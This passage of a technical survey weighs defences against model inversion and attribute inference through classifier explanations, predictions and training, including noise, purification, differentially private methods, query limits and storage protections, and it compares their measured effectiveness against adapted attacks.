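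Oksuz and colleagues warn that researchers often test altered explanations against a fixed attacker, although an attacker can reduce random noise by combining repeated explanations. For example, if a student requests the same report ten times and a breach exposes all ten, averaging the maps cuts the noise variance to a tenth.

GNIME resists this simple form of averaging because its generator has no random input. The same map and prediction always give the same altered map, so an attacker learns nothing more from repeated copies. An attacker might learn more from nearly identical photographs, such as frames of the same face from a camera in a car, because their maps and alterations differ slightly. The published tests use one map per photograph, so they do not measure how much an attacker could recover by combining frames.

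They also do not cover an attacker who has several types of map, or one map for each class. The altered maps might reveal the face when combined, even if each is harmless by itself. Oksuz and colleagues recommend testing all the information a service releases as a set, against the strongest joint attack.

An attacker could also use a surrogate to clean the altered maps. They would collect the altered maps of their own photographs, compute the surrogate's unaltered maps of the same photographs, and train a network to convert the altered maps into the unaltered ones. Like attention transfer, this would add no information about the victim's photograph, but it might help a network use whatever information survives in the altered map.

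### Releasing fewer or coarser maps

Limiting the number of maps is simple, but an attacker may get most of what they need from one map. In Zhao and colleagues' emotion experiment, going from six Grad-CAM maps to one would remove only about 15% of the attack's successes. Withholding the separate feature maps would also leave most of the leakage in place.

Coarser maps are more promising. Averaging a 128-by-128 gradient map over blocks of eight-by-eight pixels reduces it from 16,384 scores to 256 and removes fine texture. It also removes much of any random noise the service has added, so the protection from the two measures is not simply additive. For a photograph that shows only a face, 256 scores are still a lot. The Grad-CAM maps behind the 33-fold increase on the emotion task had that many. On ImageNet-100, where a Grad-CAM cell covers a larger part of a more varied scene, the map added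 little to the attack. The protection probably depends on how much of a face fits into one cell, which would also determine whether the user can tell an eye from a mouth.

For tabular data, the service could report only which features counted for and against the person, without the scores. An attacker could then no longer recover a feature's exact value from its Shapley value. In a linear model, however, the signs would still show whether each feature was above or below average, which is enough to reveal the person's sex if the model uses it as a feature.

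### Adding noise to feature scores

Noise on Shapley values runs into a similar conflict. Take the earlier linear model $3a - 2b + 5$, in which $a$ has a mean of 4 and a person's Shapley value of 6 reveals that $a$ is 6. If the service adds noise $\eta$ to the value $s_i$, the attacker's estimate is off by $\eta / w_i$. Relative to the feature's distance from its mean, the error is

$$\frac{\eta / w_i}{x_i - \mu_i} = \frac{\eta}{s_i} .$$

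The right-hand side is the relative error in the explanation. Noise of 3 makes the attacker's estimate of $a$ wrong by 1, which is half of the person's distance from the mean, but it also makes the reported contribution wrong by half its true value. In a linear model, noise therefore hides a feature's value only as much as it distorts the feature's score. The ranking of the features may stay the same if their scores are far apart.

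Researchers have tested adding noise to explanations as a defence against attribute inference. According to Oksuz and colleagues, Allana and Dara measured the attack's success, the faithfulness of the noisy explanations and the model's usefulness together. A related study, *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), tested the defence on Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, SHAP and LIME. Both random noise and noise calibrated to mislead the attack brought attribute inference close to random guessing. Calibrated noise worked better for SmoothGrad, and random noise worked better for the other three methods. Gaussian noise generally protected better than Laplace noise, which has more extreme values, except with LIME.

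The study attributes the protection to noise that acts like an adversarial example and misleads the attack's classifier. If that is the mechanism, the defence may weaken when the attacker trains on the altered explanations. In the GNIME experiments, noise optimised against one fixed network lost much of its effect once the attacker trained on the altered maps. Attribute inference is also easier to stop than reconstruction in one respect, because the defender has to hide one feature instead of a whole record.

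### Differentially private explanations

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee rather than experimental evidence, but the guarantee covers records other than the one being explained. Patel, Shokri and Zick (2020), in *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy*, consider explanations similar to LIME. To explain a prediction for a record $z$, the service takes a set $X$ of other records, labels them with the target model, and fits a linear function that gives more weight to records near $z$. The function's coefficients are the explanation $\phi$, and they can leak information about the records in $X$, which are often the training data.

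Patel and colleagues fit the function by gradient descent and add Gaussian noise at every step. For any two sets $X$ and $X'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible explanations, the result satisfies

$$\Pr[\phi(z, X) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\, \Pr[\phi(z, X') \in S] + \delta .$$

When $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, including or removing one person's record hardly changes the explanation, so an attacker can learn little about whether that record was there. But $z$ is the same on both sides of the inequality, so the condition doesn't limit what the explanation reveals about $z$. A service that returned the user's photograph as its explanation would satisfy the condition with $\epsilon = \delta = 0$, because the photograph doesn't depend on $X$.

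More data widens this gap. The noise needed for a given $\epsilon$ shrinks as $X$ grows, so the private explanation approaches the ordinary one, including whatever the ordinary one reveals about $z$. In a test on 12,156 small photographs of facial expressions, the explanations looked meaningful once $\epsilon$ exceeded 0.07. On film reviews, with $\epsilon$ at about 0.1, an average of 3.9 of their five most influential words matched LIME's. These are good results for the people in $X$, but an inversion network also needs a readable map of a face, and Patel and colleagues did not test inversion.

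Each new explanation also reveals a little more about $X$. If each has an $\epsilon$ of 0.01, adding up the losses gives an $\epsilon$ of 15 after 1,500 explanations, and $e^{15}$ is over three million, so the guarantee would be worthless. Tighter accounting brings the total to about 2.2. Patel and colleagues reduce it further by reusing earlier explanations. A record close to one already explained gets the same explanation, which uses none of the privacy budget. For other records, earlier explanations give the fitting procedure a better starting point. When the budget runs out, the service can fit new explanations to the ones it has already released, with some loss of quality.

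Extending the guarantee to the query input would mean defining neighbours so that $z$ can change as well as one record of $X$. If any two photographs counted as neighbours, an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 would make any given explanation almost equally likely for every face, so it could explain little about any of them. A weaker version could protect only differences between similar inputs. Oksuz and colleagues list a suitable definition for the explained input as an open problem.

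### DeepLeak and membership inference

A defence can also work well against a different attack. *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) tried to stop explanations from revealing whether a picture was in the training set. It tested 15 explanation methods on small colour photographs and traffic signs.

For explanation methods with adjustable settings, DeepLeak searches for settings that leak less. LIME and SHAP, for example, can divide the image into fewer, larger patches. For methods without such settings, including plain gradients, DeepLeak clips extreme scores, sets weak ones to zero and then adds Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10, an attack that wrongly flags one non-member in a thousand could identify 5.24% of training pictures from gradient maps before these changes and 0.06% after. Across methods, the paper reports that leakage fell by 46.5% to 95%.

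The average loss of usefulness was at most 3.3%, but the measure behind that figure is doubtful. It records how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, and counts a smaller change as better, so a blank map that never changed would score perfectly. In one test on traffic signs, adding noise to gradient maps improved the score by 88%. This can't mean that the noise made the maps more informative, and Ben Hmida and colleagues attribute the improvement to the noise masking the effect of small changes to the input. They also state that their defence gives no formal guarantee.

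Clipping and masking do not necessarily protect a query input. In the investment example, gradient times input gave scores of 1,050 and 200. Clipping at 500 hides the first amount, but the attacker still learns that it is at least 476. The second score is below the limit, so it still reveals the second amount exactly. In an explanation of a face image, clipping flattens the strongest scores but leaves their positions, which an inversion network can use. DeepLeak's noise might help more, but the paper chose its level by running a membership attack, so there is no reason to expect that level to suit inversion.

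### Which defences have faced inversion

| Defence | What it is meant to protect | Test against inversion |
|---|---|---|
| GNIME | The explained photograph | Yes, with an attacker retrained on altered maps |
| Random or optimised noise on maps | The explained photograph | Yes, as comparisons for GNIME |
| Fewer or coarser maps | The explained record | Partly, through attacks that used different numbers and types of map |
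| Noise on feature scores | Attributes of the explained record | Attribute inference only |
| Differentially private explanations | Records used to compute the explanation | No |
| DeepLeak | Membership in the training data | No |

Oksuz and colleagues also cite a case in which altering explanations did not stop an attacker from copying the model. A small adversarial change to each explanation lowered the attack's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points. Explanations that no longer help with inversion could therefore still help an attacker train a surrogate.

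### Explanations the attacker makes

All these defences act on something the service releases. Attention transfer works without a released map, so altering or withholding the map does not stop it. Oksuz and colleagues make the same point about all explanations that attackers derive themselves.

Jeong and colleagues excluded this attack from the threats GNIME addresses. They argue that it depends on copying the target, so the service should defend against copying, and that an attacker with a good copy could launch many other attacks. This argument fits a surrogate trained on the target's answers better than it fits the original experiments, in which Zhao and colleagues trained their surrogate on the attacker's own labelled photographs. In those experiments, a defence against copying could disrupt the attack only by spoiling the predictions used to train the inversion networks or the stolen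 prediction itself.

Withholding or altering the map removes the extra information it gives about the photograph, which was nearly all the information the attacker had on the emotion task. Where the prediction itself identifies people, attention transfer may be a greater privacy risk than the information GNIME leaves in the map. By the earlier rough estimate for CelebA, attention transfer would identify about 4.7% of people, compared with 3.3% for an attack that uses an LRP map protected by GNIME.

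## Defences that act on predictions, training and access

Attention transfer and surrogate attacks need only the target's predictions. To stop them, a service has to change the predictions it publishes, train its model differently, or control who can query the model and read its stored records.

### Publishing less of the probability vector

The simplest change is to round the probabilities. With six emotions and two decimal places, about 97 million different predictions are still possible. One decimal place leaves 3,003, and returning only the label leaves six. In practice, many faces get the same prediction, because a confident model often returns 1.00 for one emotion and 0.00 for the other five. Rounding therefore hides the most about clear-cut photographs and the least about ambiguous ones, for which several probabilities remain above zero.

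Rounding also hinders an attacker who estimates gradients by changing one pixel at a time, since most small changes no longer alter the published numbers. It is less effective against an inversion model, because the attacker can train that model on predictions rounded in the same way. Yang and colleagues trained an inversion model on truncated predictions and still recovered a recognisable face.

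If the service returns only a label, an inversion model can at best reconstruct the average image for that label. For the emotion service, this is one of six generic faces. A face recogniser's label, however, still identifies the person. Class inversion also still works with labels alone, and LOKT reached 93.9% attack accuracy this way.

Users also lose information when the model returns only a label. A driver who sees only "angry" cannot tell whether the model's confidence was 51% or 99%, which matters in a dispute.

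### Purifying the probabilities

A service can instead keep publishing probabilities but remove what makes each prediction distinctive. *Defending Model Inversion and Membership Inference Attacks via Prediction Purification* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2020) does this with a second network, the purifier. The purifier is an autoencoder, which encodes its input and then reconstructs it. It learns the common patterns of scores from reference photographs outside the target's training set, and moves unusual predictions towards those patterns.

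If $p$ is the target's prediction for photograph $x$, $y$ its most likely class, $G$ the purifier and $h$ an inversion model that keeps training against it, the purifier minimises

$$\lVert G(p) - p \rVert_2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\big(G(p), y\big) - \alpha\,\lVert h(G(p)) - x \rVert_2 .$$

The first term keeps the scores close to the originals, the second preserves the label, and the third makes the reconstruction worse.

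On a model that recognises 530 people, this raised the attack's pixel error from 0.0114 to 0.0448 and lowered the model's accuracy from 77.7% to 77.5%. A purifier trained without the third term reached 0.0443, so nearly all the protection came from making the predictions more alike. A later version, *Purifier* (2022), reached 0.0454. The error rose much less on other data, by 4% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on a set of shopping records.

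The purifier changed the scores by less than 5.5%, but this figure is a poor measure of how much information it removed. Raising a probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 adds little to the measured distortion, but it is a tenfold change that would affect an inversion model that takes logarithms. Because such small differences can carry information, some of it may also remain after purification. If a purifier moved every score nine-tenths of the way towards its class average, an attacker with enough decimal places could multiply the remaining differences by ten to restore the original ones. Rounding the purified scores would make this harder.

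Returning only labels or adding random noise also reduced inversion in the 2020 experiments, but destroyed the confidence information that users might need. The purifier needs suitable reference photographs for training. Training it on CIFAR-10 objects instead of faces reduced the recogniser's accuracy to 50.3%.

### Misleading the attacker's training

An attacker has to train the inversion model on the service's predictions, so the service can corrupt the training data by altering them. *Defending Against Neural Network Model Inversion Attacks via Data Poisoning* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence called LPA, which adds a small change $\delta$ to every prediction without changing its most likely class.

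To choose the change, the service trains a substitute for the attacker's inversion model. Let $\theta$ be the substitute's weights, $L_{\text{private}}$ its reconstruction error on the private photographs, and $L_{\text{attack}}(\delta)$ the error it would minimise when trained on altered predictions. The service looks for

$$\max_\delta\; \cos\Big(-\nabla_\theta L_{\text{private}},\; \nabla_\theta L_{\text{attack}}(\delta)\Big).$$

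When the two directions agree, each training step that improves the attacker's results on their own photographs makes the reconstructions of private photographs worse.

Zhou and colleagues tested LPA on a recogniser of 100 people from FaceScrub, on objects and on digits. The table gives attack accuracy.

| Target's data | Attacker's inversion model | No defence | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | Same design as the substitute | 32.3% | 5.1% |
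| FaceScrub | One more block of layers | 33.7% | 20.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Same design as the substitute | 46.1% | 38.6% |
| MNIST | Diffusion model, a different kind of image generator | 79.3% | 68.6% |

The defence did not change the target model's accuracy. On FaceScrub, it altered predictions by an average of only 0.0034 and took about 10 milliseconds per photograph. But its protection depends heavily on guessing the attacker's network correctly. Adding one block of layers to that network restored more than half of the lost attack accuracy.

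The paper is also inconsistent about whether the defence alters the prediction that the attacker finally inverts. In one definition it is unaltered, but in another passage it is altered like every other prediction. Testing on unaltered predictions would favour the defence, because the inversion model would have been trained on altered ones.

An attacker may not need to recover the original predictions, which Zhou and colleagues argue is impossible because the service alters all of them. The changes are so small that rounding the predictions to two decimal places before training would remove much of the added signal, along with some useful information. The defence also leaves every label intact, so it would not affect a surrogate trained on labels, as in LOKT. Zhou and colleagues test neither approach.

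Protecting a model's predictions does not protect explanations released with them. Oksuz and colleagues cite a test of MemGuard, a defence that alters predicted probabilities to prevent membership inference. In that test, attacks that also used explanations still scored 0.872 to 0.885, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Making nearby inputs indistinguishable

In *Robust Privacy*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examine how much one label reveals about the input when a service returns only labels. An input $x$ has $(R,\alpha)$-Robust Privacy if, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, every input within distance $R$ of $x$ gets the same label.

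The privacy guarantee follows directly. Suppose an attacker knows that the input was either $x$ or a particular neighbour within that distance, each equally likely. If both get the same label, the label is no help and the attacker is right half the time. Even if the attacker always wins when the labels differ, the success rate is at most

$$\tfrac12(1-\alpha) + \alpha = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{\alpha}{2}.$$

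With $\alpha = 0.01$, that is 50.5%.

To make labels stable in this way, the service uses randomised smoothing. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. If $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, $p_A$ a lower bound on the share of noisy copies that get the winning label, and $p_B$ an upper bound on the share for any other label, then

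$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

This radius is tiny for a photograph. It is 0.128 when $\sigma = 0.1$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$. A 64-by-64 colour photograph has 12,288 values, each between 0 and 1, so a change of this size spread evenly over them alters each by about 0.001, less than the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file. The guarantee only hides which of two almost identical photographs the user sent, so it doesn't conceal whose face was in the photograph.

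The guarantee is more useful for a row of tabular data. Jin and colleagues trained a model to flag high-risk patients and let the attacker know everything about a patient except their age. Without smoothing, the model made no errors, and a positive label let the attacker narrow the age to a median range of 23.5 years. Smoothing widened that range to 27.7 years at 92.9% accuracy and to 30.0 years at 84.2% accuracy.

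They also tested smoothing against BREP-MI, the class inversion attack that probes where labels change. The table shows results with 100 noisy copies per query.

| Noise | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 100% |
| 0.03 | 44% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 21% | 98.4% |
| 0.06 | 17% | 95.0% |
| 0.08 | 8% | 81.6% |

Noise of 0.1 reduced attack success to 4% and presumably lowered the model's accuracy below 81.6%. The accuracy test used one photograph of each of the 1,000 people. These were probably training photographs, because the unprotected model identified everyone correctly. The noise could reduce accuracy more on new photographs.

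Smoothing works against BREP-MI because that attack relies on labels that change between nearby pictures. A surrogate attack learns from labels across the whole range of faces, and smoothing leaves most of those labels unchanged. When Jin and colleagues let an attacker copy a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier, the copy's accuracy fell mainly as the classifier's own accuracy fell. They recommend other measures against copying, such as query limits.

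### Training a model that gives less away

Some defences change the target's training. MID, short for mutual information defence, penalises the information that predictions contain about inputs. With $X$ as the input, $\hat Y$ as the prediction and $I$ as their mutual information, the model minimises

$$L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, I(X;\hat Y).$$

Making predictions depend less on the input conflicts with classification, because a prediction has to depend on the input to be correct. *Unknown-Aware Bilateral Dependency Optimization for Defending Against Model Inversion Attacks* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative called BiDO, which reduces the dependence between the input and the model's internal features while increasing the dependence between those features and the correct label. This is meant to keep the information that identifies the class and discard the rest of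 the photograph.

Transfer learning confines private information to the network's later layers. The developer trains most of the network on public data, then adjusts only those layers on the private photographs. Trap-MID hides trapdoors in the model, so an attacker's search ends at an artificial pattern instead of a face.

Negative label smoothing changes the training targets. An ordinary target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For $C$ classes, smoothing by $\alpha$ replaces these with

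$$1 - \alpha + \frac{\alpha}{C} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\alpha}{C}.$$

With 100 classes and $\alpha = -0.05$, the targets become 1.0495 for the correct class and −0.0005 for each of the others. No probability can reach these values, so training keeps pushing the model towards greater confidence.

Overconfidence can block an attack without removing the private information from the model. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidently Wrong* that BiDO, negative label smoothing and MIDRE (which erases random parts of the training photographs) all make a face recogniser overconfident about strangers. An attacker searching for a victim's face soon reaches a stranger's face that the model assigns to the victim with near certainty. The gradient then almost vanishes, so the search stops.

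Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by raising the softmax temperature of the defended models from 4 to 35. The labels and test accuracy stayed the same, but white-box attack accuracy rose from 29% to 84%. A black-box attacker could train a surrogate on published probabilities softened in the same way.

The false confidence is itself a security problem, because recognisers often reject strangers by requiring a minimum confidence. At the threshold that accepts 95% of enrolled people, an ordinary model in these tests also accepted 19% of strangers, while the model with negative label smoothing accepted 98%.

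### Attacks adapted to the defence

Published tests of these defences mostly used one white-box attack, PPA, with fixed settings. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, kept PPA's image generator and the defended models. They replaced the loss that guides the search with ordinary or negatively smoothed cross-entropy and made the initial steps ten times as large. The negatively smoothed loss still gives a useful gradient when the model's confidence is close to 100%.

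The table shows attack accuracy before the changes and for the strongest version of the attack. It includes Mixup, a standard training technique that blends pairs of photographs and their labels.

| Training method | FaceScrub | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% → 96.9% | 45.9% → 69.5% |
| MID | 39.1% → 59.0% | 47.4% → 78.1% |
| BiDO | 75.4% → 87.6% | 36.2% → 52.1% |
| Transfer learning | 15.1% → 45.9% | 28.1% → 51.3% |
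| Negative label smoothing | 10.5% → 69.2% | 34.0% → 35.9% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% → 87.3% | 9.2% → 30.2% |
| Mixup | 48.8% → 90.6% | 25.6% → 66.8% |

Most of the defences still helped, since the adapted attack did better against an undefended model. But the protection was much smaller than in the standard test, and on CelebA the model with MID leaked more than the undefended one. The results for negative label smoothing differ too much between the two datasets for either to be a reliable estimate for other datasets.

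Zhang and colleagues recommended Mixup because it reduced the standard attack's accuracy on FaceScrub from 85.9% to 10.9% without the false confidence. They may have blended the photographs more strongly than Smith, Torp and Breuer did, which would explain the lower starting figure. They did not test their version against the adapted attack.

The results also depended on which classifier was used to evaluate the reconstructions. For a model trained to withstand small malicious changes to its input, the usual classifier recognised 43.0% of the reconstructions, while a classifier trained in the same robust way recognised 90.1% of them.

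Smith and colleagues also found that models whose predictions withstand small changes to the input tend to leak more. Their explanation is that robust models rely on visible features such as the eyes and mouth, which an attacker can turn back into a face. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) similarly argues that MID and BiDO protect privacy because models trained with them rely on fragile features, not because those models depend less on the input.

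### What this means for a black-box attacker

The adapted attack uses the target's real gradients, which a black-box attacker cannot access, so 69.2% does not estimate what such an attacker would achieve against negative label smoothing. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* states that researchers have tested black-box attacks mainly on low-resolution images, and that recent white-box attacks should outperform them.

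The reason for the failures still matters to a black-box attacker. If a defence only obstructs the search for a face that the model still encodes, an attacker may avoid the obstruction by training a surrogate in the ordinary way on the target's labels, because the surrogate's gradients need not vanish where the target's do. But if the defended model labels many strangers as the victim, the surrogate is trained on misleading labels. Smith and colleagues did not run surrogate attacks, so their results don't show which effect is stronger.

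They also do not cover instance inversion with a trained inversion model. Zhou and colleagues tested MID directly in this setting, as a comparison for LPA. On FaceScrub, MID reduced the inversion model's attack accuracy from 32.3% to 25.6% and the target model's accuracy by about one percentage point.

Because robustness is linked to leakage, Robust Privacy might help attackers who train surrogates. Its smoothing makes labels more stable, which defeats an attacker who probes nearby pictures. But a surrogate trained on those stable labels might rely more on visible features, and its gradients could then be more useful for drawing a face. This is speculation, which could be tested by running LOKT against a smoothed target.

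### Differentially private training

Differentially private training extends the guarantee described earlier for explanations to the model itself. Adding or removing one training record changes the probability that training produces a model in any given set by at most a factor of $e^{\epsilon}$, apart from a small allowance $\delta$.

The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each step, it computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each of the $B$ records in a batch, shortens any gradient longer than $c$, and adds Gaussian noise in proportion to $c$:

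$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \min\Big(1, \frac{c}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\Big) + \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 c^2 I)\right).$$

The shortening limits what one record can contribute, and the noise hides the contribution that remains.

The guarantee covers only training records, so it does not protect a new user's query input. Suppose a bank trains its linear loan model with DP-SGD, and the noise changes the weight of feature $a$ from 3 to 3.1. If the mean of $a$ is 4, a customer with $a = 6$ receives a Shapley value of 6.2. An attacker who has learned the weight through queries can divide 6.2 by 3.1 and add 4 to recover the 6 exactly, just as they could have without the noise.

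Differential privacy's guarantee is relevant to class inversion but may cover too little. It protects one photograph, while a face recogniser usually trains on many photographs of each person. If $\epsilon$ is 0.5 for one photograph, it is 10 for twenty, which allows the twenty together to change the probability of a training outcome by a factor of up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A developer could define a record as all of a person's photographs, but a recogniser that behaves almost the same with or without them can hardly learn to recognise that person.

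Keeping a model usefully accurate often requires so little noise that the formal privacy guarantee becomes meaningless. In Jin and colleagues' tests against BREP-MI, a model trained with DP-SGD kept 97.3% accuracy, but the attack still succeeded 44% of the time. More noise reduced the attack's success rate to 17%, but accuracy was then 61.7% and $\epsilon$ was still in the millions.

The differential privacy guarantee extends to explanations that the service computes from the private model alone, since further processing cannot reveal more about the training records. If the explanation method uses other private data, that data needs separate protection. Oksuz and colleagues add that an outsider can still build a surrogate of a differentially private model.

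### Limiting and monitoring queries

A query limit slows the training of a surrogate or an inversion model, but how much depends on the attack. If a service allowed each account 1,000 queries a day, LOKT's 12.7 million queries would take one account almost 35 years. The 9,650 queries behind Zhao and colleagues' inversion model would take ten days, and SMILE's 3,500 queries for one victim would take four. The attack on Shapley values can start with 100 queries and would finish the same day. A much lower limit would also block ordinary customers, such as a school that submits many frames from a classroom camera.

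An attacker can also spread the queries over many accounts (a Sybil attack), and using ten would reduce the ten days to one.

Detection systems look for unusual patterns instead of high volume. PRADA, a detector for model extraction, checks whether the distances between one client's queries follow the bell curve typical of ordinary use. BREP-MI might stand out because it sends groups of 32 closely related faces. But an attacker who trains an inversion model can send ordinary photographs once each and look much like any other customer. Oksuz and colleagues report the same problem for attacks that copy a model from a small number of informative explanations.

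None of this protects a report that somebody has already stolen, because a trained inversion model needs no further queries.

### Protecting stored reports

An attacker can reconstruct much of a face from a prediction and a saliency map, which a service may keep because it believes they are safer to store than the photograph. Oksuz and colleagues therefore recommend treating explanation reports as sensitive data. The protections they list are authentication, access only for staff who need it, encryption in storage and in transit, limits on how long the service keeps reports, and logs of who opened them.

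Encryption makes a stolen disk or an intercepted message unreadable without the key, but an employee with access can still read the report. Access rules reduce the number of such employees, and logs help identify who misused their access. None of these measures protects a report that a student posts on social media, but the service can warn users that a saliency map may reveal their face.

Deleting reports limits how many a breach can expose. A service that produces 1,000 reports a day and keeps them for three years holds over a million, while one that deletes them after 30 days holds 30,000. The student or driver may need the report to dispute a decision, so the service would have to keep it at least until the deadline for complaints. Keeping the photograph and recomputing the explanation on request would not help, because a breach would then expose the photograph itself.

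These are standard security measures. The argument for using them is based on how the attacks work, and researchers have not measured how much the measures reduce inversion in practice.

### Matching defences to attack routes

| Defence | Attack route it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding or truncating probabilities | Inversion from a prediction; gradient estimates | An attacker trained on truncated predictions still recovered recognisable faces |
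| Returning only a label | Inversion from a prediction | Reduces reconstruction quality; LOKT still recovers class images |
| Purification | Inversion from a prediction | Pixel error rose fourfold on faces, but only 4% to 7% on other data |
| LPA | Training an inversion model on the target's predictions | Attack accuracy fell from 32% to 5%, but only to 20% against a different network |
| Robust Privacy | Class inversion by probing labels; attribute inference from a label | BREP-MI fell from 73% to 21% with 98.4% accuracy; little protection against copying |
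| MID | Inversion from a prediction; class inversion | Inversion model fell from 32% to 26%; adapted white-box attack reached 59% on FaceScrub |
| BiDO, transfer learning, negative label smoothing, Trap-MID | Class inversion using gradients | Adapted white-box attacks reached 46% to 88% on FaceScrub |
| Differentially private training | Leakage about individual training records | Mathematical proof; no guarantee for a query input |
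| Query limits and detection | Training a surrogate or inversion model through queries | Indirect; weak against few queries or many accounts |
| Access control, encryption and deletion | Theft of stored predictions and explanations | Recommended, but not measured against inversion |
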